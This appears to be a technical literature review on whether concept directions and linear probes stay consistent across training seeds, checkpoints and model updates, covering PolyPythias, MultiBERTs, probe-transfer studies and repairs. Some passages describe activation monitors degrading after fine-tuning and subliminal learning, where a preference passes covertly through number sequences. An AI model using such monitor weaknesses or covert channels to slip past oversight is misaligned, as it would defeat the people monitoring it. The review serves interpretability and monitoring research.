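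*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced CKA, the measure criticised in *Dogs aren’t Cars*. Kapoor and colleagues later reported that the 2019 study found a layer's closest match in a network trained from different initial weights is usually the layer at the same depth. This supports comparing corresponding layers across seeds, but it provides little evidence about when in training those layers become similar.

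Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, tracked agreement between seeds during training. They aligned pairs of image networks after each of the first ten epochs, or passes through the training data, using linear regression, Procrustes alignment and one-to-one matching of neurons. Nearly all the eventual alignment appeared within the first epoch, well before accuracy leveled off. They conclude that most of the convergence comes from the architecture and the statistics of the images rather than from the final solution to the task.

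This doesn't mean that language models also converge early, because a whole Pythia run is only about one epoch, or one pass through its training text. Kapoor and colleagues also found that agreement varies with depth and is closest in the earliest layers. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, describes earlier findings that lower layers converge early while higher layers change more gradually. Averaging over layers, as de Varda and colleagues did, could hide such differences.

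### From overall similarity to one concept

If two seeds have exactly the same distances between the activations of every pair of inputs, some rotation or reflection maps one set of activations onto the other. After this alignment, every difference-of-means direction is the same in both seeds. When the distances match only approximately, even a very high similarity score does not guarantee that the direction for a particular concept will match.

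CKA shows why. For activation matrices A and B with the column means removed, it is

CKA = ‖AᵀB‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ · ‖BᵀB‖)

Suppose two seeds share ten directions exactly, each with a variance of 1. Each seed also has an eleventh direction, with a variance of 0.1, that is uncorrelated with everything in the other seed. CKA is then 10/10.01, or 0.999, but if a concept lies along the eleventh direction, the seeds do not share it at all. Conversely, two models with low overall similarity could still share a concept's direction exactly.

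High overall similarity between networks also doesn't imply that their raw directions match. *Measured or Real?* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.924 between image networks that differed only in their seed. The average correlation between coordinates with the same index was only 0.005, but it rose to 0.902 after Procrustes alignment.

Some measures that look like comparisons between seeds are weaker still. Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, trained language models with three seeds for ten billion tokens and calculated how similar each layer was to every other layer in the same model. The resulting patterns correlated above 0.99 across seeds, which shows that the models divide processing among layers in similar ways. But this method doesn't compare activations between seeds, so the correlations would be just as high if the seeds' concepts lay along unrelated directions.

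Outputs constrain directions even less, since relabelling changes the directions but not the outputs. There is one limited exception. If two models assign identical probabilities to every token on every text, their output scores differ only by a constant for each context. If their output matrices also have full rank, a linear map connects the activations those matrices read. That map can stretch as well as rotate, and earlier layers can still differ. Models trained from different seeds never agree exactly, so small differences in output can accompany large differences in directions that have little effect on predictions.

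No published study of language models appears to have aligned seeds at matched checkpoints and then tracked the angle between their directions for a labelled concept. McCann aligned fully trained Pythia seeds and, separately, two checkpoints of one run. De Varda and colleagues came closer by fitting, at each of 29 checkpoints, the rotation that best matched one seed's individual axes to the other's, then testing the match on held-out sentences.

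Even with this rotation, the match peaked between steps 500 and 2,000 in all sizes above 14 million parameters, then fell and only partly recovered. It followed the same course with the original axes and after a random rotation, so the early peak doesn't depend on any particular axes. This may be because early activations vary along only a few directions, so many coordinates carry nearly the same information and are easy to match. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found that the effective number of dimensions in their Pythia model first grew and later shrank, which would fit both the fall and the partial recovery.

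At 160 and 410 million parameters, the match between individual axes was highest early in training, while the overall geometry kept becoming more similar across seeds until the end. The axis match weights every coordinate equally, whereas high-variance directions dominate the overall geometry. A broad concept such as topic might therefore become more reproducible late in training even if the direction for a rare grammatical category does not.

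## Does the difference between seeds come from the initial weights or from the data order?

The limited direct evidence points to the initial weights. Early in training, BERT models that started from the same weights but saw slightly different text had more similar probe subspaces than models that started from different weights. But the initial weights also determine how a model numbers its coordinates, which explains at least part of that gap. Pythia runs that share their initial weights and data order can still end up far apart, because tiny differences at the start of training can have large effects by the end.

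### Changing one thing at a time

Ordinary seeds change both the initial weights and the data order, so separating the two effects takes runs that change only one.

| | Same data order | Different data order |
|---|---|---|
| **Same initial weights** | A repeat of the same run | Only the data order differs |
| **Different initial weights** | Only the initial weights differ | Ordinary seeds |

The effects of initial weights and data order don't have to add up to the whole difference between seeds. As a hypothetical example, directions might be 88° apart between ordinary seeds, 88° apart between runs that differ only in initial weights, and 80° apart between runs that differ only in data order. Either change alone would then produce all or nearly all of the difference, so we couldn't divide the 88° into a share for each.

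Raw angles also bias the comparison toward attributing the difference to the initial weights. Because of the relabelling symmetry, two runs with independent initial weights should have nearly perpendicular raw directions even if they see the same data in the same order. Runs with the same initial weights start with the same coordinates, so their directions can stay close. We need aligned angles to tell whether the initial weights also affect what a model learns.

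### BERT models retrained from the same weights

To make early checkpoints, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues retrained five MultiBERTs from their original initial weights for 40,000 steps. The original training text was not public, so they assembled a similar corpus from public copies of BookCorpus and English Wikipedia. Retraining also let them compare each new model with the official one that started from the same weights, from step 20,000 to step 40,000.

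| Initial weights | Training data | Part of training | Angle between probe subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Similar text | Steps 20,000 to 40,000 | About 60° |
| Different | Same text, apparently in the same order | Before step 20,000 | More than 80° |
| Different | Same corpus in a different order | Step 20,000 onward | More than 80° |

The middle row comes from comparing the retrained models with one another. The paper's description suggests that all five saw the same examples in the same order, so they would have differed only in their initial weights.

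Müller-Eberstein and colleagues conclude that initial conditions affect representations more than minor differences in the training data do. This holds for raw directions, but the relabelling symmetry alone would produce the angles above 80°. The 60° angle is more informative. It is well below the chance level for most of the tasks, so runs with the same initial weights still shared part of their coordinates after 20,000 steps. But they had already moved apart by more than the 45° that a single run turns between checkpoints during its fastest learning.

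The comparison stops 2% of the way through a full MultiBERTs run, and the models could have kept separating after that. The two corpora came from the same kinds of sources, so the result doesn't show what effect a very different corpus would have. Some of the 60° could also come from differences in hardware and software, or from noise in the probes.

### The PolyPythias variants and their fault

The PolyPythias include six extra runs at 160 million parameters meant to separate the two effects. According to van der Wal and colleagues, three "data-seed" runs change only the data and three "weight-seed" runs change only the initial weights. However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that the weight-seed runs have the same initial weights and the same data order as the original Pythia-160M.

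At step 0, the weight-seed checkpoints have different random weights, but by step 1 their weights match Pythia-160M's exactly, so something had reset them. To confirm that training continued from the reset weights, Tang and colleagues looked at rows of the embedding matrix that don't belong to any real token. Training shrinks these rows without changing their direction, so their direction shows where the run started. In the final checkpoints, the rows had almost exactly the same direction as at step 1.

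To check whether two runs had the same data order, they looked for embedding rows that had not changed by early checkpoints. These rows belong to rare tokens the run has not yet seen, so two runs with the same data order should have the same unchanged rows.

The reset left one difference between the runs, in Adam's running averages of past gradients. The evidence suggests that the first gradient in these averages came from the seed's own weights, before the reset. The learning rate was zero at that step, so the weights didn't move, but the averages carried over into later updates. The first saved update after the reset had a cosine similarity of only 0.67 with Pythia-160M's, although the two runs had the same weights and the same data.

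By step 143,000, the weights of the weight-seed runs were about as far from Pythia-160M's as those of the data-seed runs. One leftover gradient therefore changed the final weights about as much as a different data order did. Distance between weights doesn't measure the angle between concept directions, but this result makes it risky to attribute all the differences in the data-seed runs to data order.

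The data-seed runs share Pythia-160M's initial weights and use different data orders, so they remain usable. But their data orders don't match those of the ordinary seeds with the same numbers, although the documentation says they should. Comparing data-seed run 1 with ordinary seed 1 therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the initial weights.

The fault has already affected at least one study's conclusions. In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each training example moves a model toward its final weights. The patterns were highly consistent across the weight-seed runs and varied somewhat more across the data-seed runs, so they suggested that data order may matter more than initialization. But the weight-seed runs were near-repeats of one run, so their consistency is not evidence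 about the effect of different initial weights.

### A rerun that differed only numerically

Tang and colleagues trained replacement models. Two of them, wc1 and wc2, use new initial weights with Pythia-160M's data order. A third, Rerun1234, uses the original initial weights, data order and version of the training code, but ran on 8 GPUs instead of 32. This changes how the software groups and sums gradients. Computers round each sum, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result.

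Rerun1234 should have been a repeat of Pythia-160M, but it was no closer to the original than a run with a different data order on one behavioral test, which measures how well a preference passes from one model to the other. If rounding alone can cause this much difference, an experimenter has to measure how much runs in the "same weights, same order" cell of the two-by-two design differ before attributing any of the data-seed difference to data order.

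Tang and colleagues also trained a version with newer code and found that the newer code lowers the learning rate on a different schedule. The older code, which the PolyPythias used, reaches its minimum rate around step 115,000 and holds it there. If a concept direction in one of those runs changes more and more slowly over the last 28,000 steps, a falling learning rate can't be the reason.

### Passing a preference through numbers

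The preference test uses subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher model to favor an animal, such as dogs, and had it generate sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student model on those numbers and measured the probability the student gave to that animal after prompts such as "My favorite animal is the". Control students learned from numbers generated by a model without the added preference.

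A run counted as a transfer if the student gave the animal a higher probability than every control student did for the same model pair and animal. The last column gives the median increase over the matching control across the runs that met this criterion.

| Teacher and student | Share of runs with transfer | Median increase, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| **Pythia-160M** | | |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
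| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| **OLMo-1B** | | |
| Same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| Same initial weights, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 |
| Different initial weights, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 |
| Different initial weights and corpus | 37% | 2.5 |

In every row, transfer was much more common than expected by chance. Among the Pythia models, sharing initial weights clearly increased transfer. For the dog preference, average transfer was 7 to 8 percentage points higher between models with the same initial weights and different data orders than between models with different initial weights. Sharing only the data order gave no detectable advantage in average transfer over sharing neither.

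The Pythia rows contain different mixtures of animals, which affects the shares. For dogs alone, the four shares are 96%, 54%, 28% and 14%, so sharing the data order seems to help in this comparison. But that difference largely disappears when the students have matching training settings and the comparison includes all runs, even those below the threshold.

The conditions ranked differently in the OLMo results. Transfer was strongest within the same model, but Tang and colleagues found no significant differences among the other three conditions. These models come from the DataDecide collection, and the experiment varied the whole training corpus instead of the order of the data within one corpus. Changing the corpus is a much bigger change than reordering it, and may make two runs so different that sharing initial weights no longer helps. The experiment also used only one animal and three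 corpora, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

The Pythia results are what we would expect if models with the same initial weights kept more of their internal structure in common, but transfer does not measure how similar their concept directions are. Swapping teacher and student sometimes changed the transfer a great deal, while the angle between two directions does not depend on their order. Preferences also passed between Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, even though no raw angle can be computed between their directions because their activation spaces have different widths.

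Weak transfer doesn't imply different directions either. In one case, the teacher and student started as copies of the same checkpoint and so had identical directions, yet transfer was weak for much of training before rising sharply.

Some of the signal seems to be in simple properties of the output. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, and the Pythia students still showed 40% to 92% of the same-model transfer. When students instead learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities, preferences passed between Pythia models in all four conditions, with no consistent advantage when teacher and student were the same model. The benefit of shared initial weights therefore depends on how the student learns from the teacher, which would be surprising if transfer depended only on the angle between their directions.

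### Training forks

A training fork shows when the outcome of a run becomes fixed. The experimenter trains a model for k steps, makes two copies, and trains both to the end on different data orders. If the copies end up alike, the first k steps had already determined the result.

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, used forks to study image classifiers. They compared the finished copies by mixing their weights, W₁ and W₂, in different proportions and measuring the error E of each mixture:

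barrier = largest value of E(a·W₁ + (1 − a)·W₂) for a between 0 and 1, minus the average of E(W₁) and E(W₂)

When the barrier is close to zero, the copies are linearly mode connected: every mixture of their weights along the straight line between them works about as well as the copies do. This usually requires the copies to have compatible coordinates. If two copies computed the same function but numbered their neurons differently, mixing their weights would combine unrelated neurons and generally give poor results.

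When Frankle and colleagues forked at the start of training, all but the smallest network had large barriers, and some mixtures did no better than random guessing. The barriers disappeared if the copies shared the first 3% of training for ResNet-20 and the first 1.5% for VGG-16, two networks trained on small images. ResNet-50, trained on the larger ImageNet collection, needed about 20%. For the two smaller networks, the result was the same when the copies trained for a full-length run after the fork, so the shorter time left after a later fork does not explain it.

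In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) also kept the data and its order the same, so the copies differed only by one small change to one copy's weights at the fork. In a ResNet-20, changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a large barrier. The same small changes had much less effect when made after only 0.5% of training.

Renumbering the neurons to match the copies did not lower the barriers, so Kwok and colleagues argue that the copies had learned different functions. A better matching method might still lower them, however. Earlier and larger changes also made the copies' internal representations less similar. The representations differed somewhat even when the barrier was zero, so a low barrier does not guarantee that concept directions match.

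The Pythia reruns look like the same effect in a language model. The weight-seed runs are in effect forks at step 1 with identical data afterwards, and the leftover gradient is the small change. In the image networks, training was less stable with Adam than with plain gradient descent, and more stable with a longer warm-up. Pythia uses both Adam and a warm-up, so we can't infer from the image results when its outcome becomes fixed.

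Language models may not become steadily more stable with longer training either. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned MultiBERTs checkpoints from steps 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million, again making a small change to one copy. On two of the five tasks, the fully trained checkpoint gave the largest barriers. This experiment tested fine-tuning, so the result may not hold for continued pretraining.

### How a fork joins drift and seed differences

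A fork makes it possible to measure within-run drift and the difference between runs from the same starting direction. Let v be the concept direction at the fork, scaled to length 1. As a derivation, suppose it later moves by an angle θ in both copies:

v₁ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u₁

v₂ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u₂

Here u₁ and u₂ have length 1, are at right angles to v, and give the direction of movement in each copy. The cosine between the two final directions is then

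v₁ · v₂ = cos²θ + sin²θ · (u₁ · u₂)

If θ is 30° and the movements are unrelated, the copies end up about 41° apart. If both copies move the same way, they end up 0° apart, even though each has drifted by 30°. Comparing the forked copies therefore separates drift that training produces consistently from drift that depends on chance. Raw angles between ordinary seeds can't separate the two, because those seeds never had a direction in common.

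Pythia-160M and its three data-seed runs are already forks at step 0, giving six pairs to compare at every checkpoint. Because of their fault, the weight-seed runs are near-repeats on the same data, so they show how far such runs separate. If their concept directions end up as far from Pythia-160M's as those of the data-seed runs do, the data-seed angles would not be evidence that data order has a specific effect. Forks at later steps would require new training runs, but they could show when a direction stops depending on chance. For example, if copies forked at step 10,000 kept nearly the same sentiment direction and copies forked at step 1,000 did not, the direction would have become fixed between those steps.

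## Does a large angle mean that a transferred probe fails?

A large angle does not necessarily mean that a transferred probe fails. In one set of tests, probes trained on a base model classified almost as accurately on later versions of it, although the concept direction had turned by up to 35°. A transferred probe keeps working if it ranks the new model's activations in much the same order as a probe trained on that model would. The angle does not predict this well because it weights all directions equally, while activations vary far more along some directions than others.

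### From angles to scores

The following derivation shows what to measure instead. Suppose we apply two probes, with weight vectors w and w′, to the same set of activations. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of those activations, which has the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal and the covariances between coordinates elsewhere. The first probe's scores have variance wᵀΣw, the second's have variance w′ᵀΣw′, and the covariance between them is wᵀΣw′. The correlation between the scores is therefore

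wᵀΣw′ / √(wᵀΣw · w′ᵀΣw′)

If every coordinate has the same variance and no two are correlated, this equals the ordinary cosine. For a probe moved between models, w is the moved probe, w′ is the new model's own probe, and Σ comes from the new model's activations.

Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 100 and 1, so Σ = diag(100, 1). The probes w = (1, 1) and w′ = (1, −1) are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. But the covariance of their scores is wᵀΣw′ = 100 − 1 = 99, and each probe's scores have a variance of 101, so the correlation is 99/101, or about 0.98. The correlation is high because the probes differ only in their weight on the second coordinate, which varies much less than the first.

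Probes separated by a small angle can also give quite different scores. In the same space, (0, 1) and (0.2, 1) are only 11° apart, but their scores have a correlation of 0.45. The second probe's small weight on the first coordinate adds a lot of variance that the other probe's scores don't include.

Two probes can also agree closely and both be bad. Suppose the new model's own probe has scores that correlate with the true labels at c, and the two probes' scores correlate at r. The moved probe's correlation with the labels is then at least

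r·c − √(1 − r²) · √(1 − c²)

With r = 0.98 and c = 0.9, this is 0.80, so the moved probe must work fairly well. With c = 0.1, it is −0.10, so the moved probe could rank the classes slightly backwards. That happens in the example if the classes differ only in the second coordinate.

### The covariance-weighted cosine in practice

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested this formula under the name Mahalanobis cosine similarity. They measured transfer by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

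The simulations used data with 500 to 1,000 coordinates but few effective dimensions. One probe was trained, and others were constructed at various angles to it. Across five kinds of data distribution, the covariance-weighted cosine explained nearly all the variation in AUC, with an R² of 0.957 to 0.999, while the ordinary cosine had an R² of 0.012 to 0.553.

The result was similar for real probes that distinguish true from false statements in Llama-3.3-70B. Ying and colleagues trained each probe on one kind of truth, such as definitions, facts about the world or events in fiction, and tested it on the others. They also included sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. The covariance-weighted cosine had an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine.

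The probe for definitions had an AUC of 0.99 on facts about the world, while the probe for sycophantic lies had an AUC of only 0.60 on definitions. The ordinary cosine was near zero for both pairs. The activations had 8,192 coordinates but fewer than 200 effective dimensions, so most of a weight vector can lie in directions that hardly affect the scores. Training barely constrains that part of the vector, so two probes that give similar scores can end up almost perpendicular.

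These transfers were between topics within one model, not between checkpoints or seeds. The measure is more useful for explaining transfer than for predicting it, because calculating it requires a probe fitted to the target data, and anyone with the labels to fit that probe can test the transfer directly. The formula still applies to any pair of linear probes, including those from the MultiBERTs and PolyPythias. The published angles for those models don't account for the covariance, so a 45° turn between checkpoints could accompany a large loss of accuracy or almost none.

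### From a base model to its successors

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) measured both the angle and the transfer for probes that detect harmful requests. The study used four base models and two successors of each, the developer's own chat model and a distilled reasoning model. DeepSeek made the distilled models by training the base models further on 800,000 examples prepared with its larger model R1.

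The training prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. The safe prompts deliberately contain alarming words, as in a question about killing a Python process. Tsatsos sorted the prompts into eight groups with shared vocabulary, held out one group at a time, and trained a probe on the other seven. The table gives the average AUC over the eight held-out groups and the angle between the two models' differences of means.

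| Base model | Angle to distilled model | Base probe on base model | Base probe on distilled model | Distilled model's own probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |

Moving a probe to the distilled model changed its AUC by −0.011 to +0.010. For the chat models, the directions turned by 17° to 34° and the AUC changed by −0.006 to +0.027. On 1,974 prompts from another collection, OR-Bench, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. The probes were less accurate on those prompts even before the transfer, so their accuracy had less room to fall.

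A turn of 35° should not lower the AUC much. If the two classes form equally sized round Gaussian clouds, turning the direction by θ multiplies the distance between the classes, measured in standard deviations of the scores, by cos θ. Tsatsos uses this formula as a reference point. Under it, a probe with an AUC of 0.93 would fall to 0.92 after a turn of 20°, 0.85 after 45° and 0.60 after 80°. For Llama-3.1-8B, the predicted AUC is 0.886, and the transferred probe scored 0.897. All four probes kept more of the separation on the distilled models than the formula predicts, which would make sense if part of each turn was in directions that do not affect the probe's scores. But the pattern comes from four models, and it did not hold consistently for the chat models.

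Distillation turned the harmfulness direction and 38 control directions by similar amounts. Tsatsos built the controls from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt starts with "How" or which half of the eight groups it belongs to. Estimation noise explains little of the turn, since correcting for noise changed the cosines by at most 0.03.

The angle depends on how the coordinates are scaled. Tsatsos first divided each coordinate by its standard deviation in the base model. Without this step, the cosine for Qwen2.5-Math-7B ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which group was held out, because a few coordinates with very large values dominated the cosine.

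### Why a successor is like a later checkpoint

A distilled or chat model starts from the base model's weights, so it shares the base model's coordinates, as a later checkpoint does with an earlier one. Models trained from different seeds don't share coordinates in this way. In Pythia, the sign symmetry of the initial weights makes an unaligned probe from another seed as likely to rank the classes in the wrong order as in the right one, even if both models represent the concept identically. The way McCann's unaligned steering vectors failed between Pythia-70M seeds is consistent with this.

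Probes can fail completely when transferred between unrelated models, even if the models have the same width. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) moved probes for trivia questions between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which both have 4,096 coordinates and 32 layers. The average AUC was 0.48, or about chance, compared with 0.97 for probes used on their own model. It rose to 0.94 when the probes used each activation's similarity to 300 shared reference inputs instead of its raw coordinates. These models differ in more than their seed, but the result again suggests that the probes failed because the coordinates were incompatible, not because the information was missing.

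A transferred probe can still fail when the updated model inherits the original model's coordinates. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and tested them unchanged after routine updates. Quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision, reduced the AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of 840 tests. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights, reduced it by that much in 43% of tests, and about 14% of the probes ended with an AUC below 0.70.

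The losses varied by concept. Across all updates, 57% of the tests for personal information had a drop of at least 0.05, compared with 8% of the tests for refusal. The refusal probes used XSTest, so the two studies agree where their prompts overlap. Tsatsos might have found larger losses with other concepts.

The choice of token may also explain part of the difference, since Duan read the last token of a prompt in chat format, while Tsatsos averaged the last eight tokens of the plain prompt. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, moved probes between base and post-trained models in six families. The probes classified German texts as written by a person or an AI. At the tokens of the text, the average loss from moving a probe was at most 0.15 standard deviations of class separation at any depth. Many of these probes were perfect, which could hide a loss, but the largest loss was still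 only 0.16 for short chat messages, where the probes had room to get worse. At the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, the average loss was 0.7 to 1.9 standard deviations in the upper third of the layers.

### Probes moved between pretraining checkpoints

Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) ran the most extensive direct test in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*. They trained probes at one pretraining checkpoint to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly, then applied them unchanged at later checkpoints. The test used six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

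| Model | Probe trained at step | AUC at that step | AUC at the last checkpoint | AUC of a later probe at the last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 200,000 | 0.764 | 0.751 | 0.778 (trained at step 1,400,000) |
| Apertus-8B | 400,000 | 0.781 | 0.743 | 0.786 (trained at the last checkpoint) |

The early probe scored about 0.03 lower than the later one on OLMo-3 and 0.04 lower on Apertus. But these probes are small transformers that read every layer, not linear probes. Linear probes had an average AUC of only 0.58 on the checkpoint that supplied their training data, so there was little performance to transfer. Another design, which learned small adjustments to the model's weights, fell from 0.67 at step 200,000 to 0.57 at the last OLMo-3 checkpoint.

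The transformer probes may have transferred well partly because they learned which questions are hard for any model. When Liu and colleagues damaged an OLMo-3 checkpoint by adding random noise to its weights, its average benchmark score fell from 0.50 to 0.29, but the probe's prediction fell only from 0.52 to 0.46. The probe was therefore not tracking the model's state very closely, and a probe that relies on the question can keep working however much the activations drift.

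Linear probes can fail quickly when training continues. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026), they fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of continued training in all six pairs tested. The number of steps alone is therefore a poor guide to how long a probe will last. Neither study used the MultiBERTs or PolyPythias, and no one seems to have published a table of linear-probe transfer between checkpoints of either family.

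Steering gives mixed results. Early persona vectors still worked on the finished OLMo-3 chat model. The vectors drifted less in Apertus, but Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that "evil" vectors from before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on its chat version. Less drift therefore did not mean better transfer for that trait, perhaps because later training had made the chat model harder to steer toward it. Steering also can't replace a direct test of probes. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that the best direction for detecting truthfulness or sentiment differed from the best one for steering in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

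### Three kinds of failure and their repairs

A transferred probe can fail because the activations' mean or scale has changed, because the coordinates have rotated, or because the layer it reads no longer encodes the concept in a readable form. A small labelled test set is enough to distinguish these causes.

| What has changed | How it shows | Repair | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean or scale | AUC holds, but the threshold gives too many errors | Recalibrate | Unlabelled text for a rough correction, labelled examples for a set error rate |
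| Coordinates | AUC falls, but a new probe works at the same layer | Align | The same unlabelled text run through both models |
| Layer | AUC falls, and a new probe works only at another layer | Retrain | A few hundred labelled examples |

Suppose further training shifts every activation in the invented sentiment model by (2, 0). The direction (3, 1) then gives the four words scores of 20, 12, 10 and 2 instead of 14, 6, 4 and −4. Their order is the same, but the old threshold of 5 now classifies "dull" as positive. Recalibrating the threshold to 11 separates the classes again.

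Tsatsos's probes appear to have had this problem. At their default threshold, they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones, although the AUC on that prompt set changed by at most 0.042.

Running the same unlabelled text through both models shows how far the scores have shifted and stretched. Setting the threshold for a chosen false-positive rate requires labelled negative examples. With 100 of them, an estimate of a 1% rate has a standard error of one percentage point, and with 1,000 the standard error is about 0.3 points. New kinds of input can require a new threshold even if the model stays the same. The threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of those in another collection.

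If the coordinates have rotated, changing the probe's threshold will not help, but mapping the new activations to the old ones can. Duan fitted such maps on unlabelled prompts and tested them in 216 cases. The probe needed no repair in 105 of these, and the map repaired it in the other 111. A repair only had to recover half the lost AUC, but the probes for personal information returned to an AUC between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of activations made the probes worse.

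Rotating the activations may not be enough to restore a probe, even within one training run. Dingeto restored the probes in all nine cases with a map that could also stretch, shear and shift the activations. Rotation alone recovered about half the drift, so Procrustes alignment would have left much of the damage unrepaired.

The text used to fit the map doesn't have to be about the concept. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between different models on neutral text, and the moved probes kept 81% to 91% of the target model's above-chance performance. For example, if the target's own probe scored 0.90 and chance was 0.50, the moved probe would score between 0.82 and 0.86. Fitting an unrestricted linear map takes at least as many independent pairs of activations as the model has coordinates (768 for BERT-Base), unless a penalty constrains the fit. Ordinary text easily supplies that many when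 every token counts as a pair, but a probe that reads only the last token of a prompt needs a separate prompt for each pair.

A transferred probe is most likely to be on the wrong layer early in training. The MultiBERTs probes shifted between layers during the first 10,000 steps, so a probe fixed to layer 6 could miss a property that had moved to another layer. Fitting new probes at every layer and keeping the best one solves this. Tsatsos trained on at most 450 labelled prompts and Duan on about 600, which gives an idea of how much labelled data this takes.

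Retraining a probe also shows how much a linear alignment could recover. Mapping the new activations h with a matrix A and then applying the old weights w gives the score w·(Ah), which equals (Aᵀw)·h. An aligned probe is therefore another linear probe on the new activations, and a probe retrained on enough labelled data should do at least as well. This means alignment can't recover any loss that remains after retraining, unless the retrained probe had too little data. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) followed probes that identify which item a prompt had paired with a given name. During post-training, the accuracy of an unchanged probe changed differently from that of a probe retrained at each checkpoint. In 42 of Duan's cases, retrained probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so very little of the loss in those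 cases was beyond the reach of alignment.

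## How much of the variation in probe transfer comes from the seed?

No published study appears to have measured the seed's share of the variation in probe transfer. The answer depends on what researchers move from one model to another. When they train a new probe in every model, accuracy hardly varies with the seed. When they move a probe unchanged, transfers between seeds average near chance, and the seed's share can look small even though changing the seed stopped the probe from working. For transfer after alignment, the closest results all use a single source seed, so they can't show how much the choice of that seed matters.

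### What researchers move

When researchers transfer only the probing method, they fit a new probe to each model using the same labelled examples. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found only minor differences in performance between their five MultiBERTs seeds, and the macro-F1 scores that van der Wal and colleagues report for the PolyPythias also vary little between seeds. Neither study repeated the fits, so even this small variation includes some noise from fitting.

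*When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) measured how much probe scores vary with the training seed and with refitting the probe, using models trained on the board game Othello. Across three training seeds, the standard deviation of the probes' skill score was at most 0.004. Refitting a linear probe on a fixed model, with new starting weights and a new held-out split, changed the score by at most 0.0007. Results from methods for editing the models' internal state varied more across training seeds, with standard deviations of up to 0.034 even for the methods that worked.

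In the second case, a probe is transferred unchanged. The closest results are McCann's, whose autoencoders and steering vectors failed to transfer between Pythia-70M seeds without alignment. In the third case, a rotation is applied first, which restored most of the explained variance of McCann's autoencoders. But every autoencoder and vector that McCann moved between Pythia seeds came from seed 1. If seed 1 were an unusually good source, all the transfers would look better than usual, and there would be no way to tell from the data.

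### The nearest published figure

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, report how much of the variation in a related quantity, generalization after fine-tuning, comes from the seed. They trained 278 small transformers on statements about geometric relations between cities, changing only the seed. The models' final losses were within 5% of each other, but their accuracy on an unfamiliar kind of question after fine-tuning ranged from 0.07 to 0.50.

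To divide up this variation, Yang and Park fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen models ten times each, with a different fine-tuning seed every time. The pretraining seed accounted for 73.6% of the variance. Their figures match a standard formula for n repetitions per model:

share = (F − 1) / (F − 1 + n)

Here F is n times the variance of the models' average scores, divided by the variance between repetitions on the same model. With F = 29 and n = 10, the share is 28/38, or about 74%.

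A second test, with seven models and 14 repetitions each, gave 89.9%. Yang and Park chose those seven to span the range from best to worst, which increases the variance between models, so 73.6% is the better estimate for random seeds. Neither figure applies to probes, because fitting a probe, unlike fine-tuning, doesn't change the model.

In another of their experiments, they combined the initial weights of ten seeds with the data orders of the same ten seeds, giving 100 models. A seed's original score did not predict how well its initial weights did with other data orders (r = −0.12) or how well its data order did with other initial weights (r = 0.02). Good results came from particular combinations of the two, so it isn't enough to look at each source of randomness separately. Probe transfer could likewise depend on which two seeds are involved, and not just on how good each is on average.

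### A variance model for a transfer score

Researchers have divided up variance in this way before. *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (2021) splits a model's expected loss on each test item into a squared bias and three variances, due to the pretraining seed, the fine-tuning seed and the checkpoint. A transfer score needs more terms because it involves two models. The following model is a derivation, not a published result. It describes a probe fitted on source seed i and tested on target seed j at the same training step t:

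score = μ + source_i + target_j + pair_ij + checkpoint_t + concept_c + sample_k + items_m + rest

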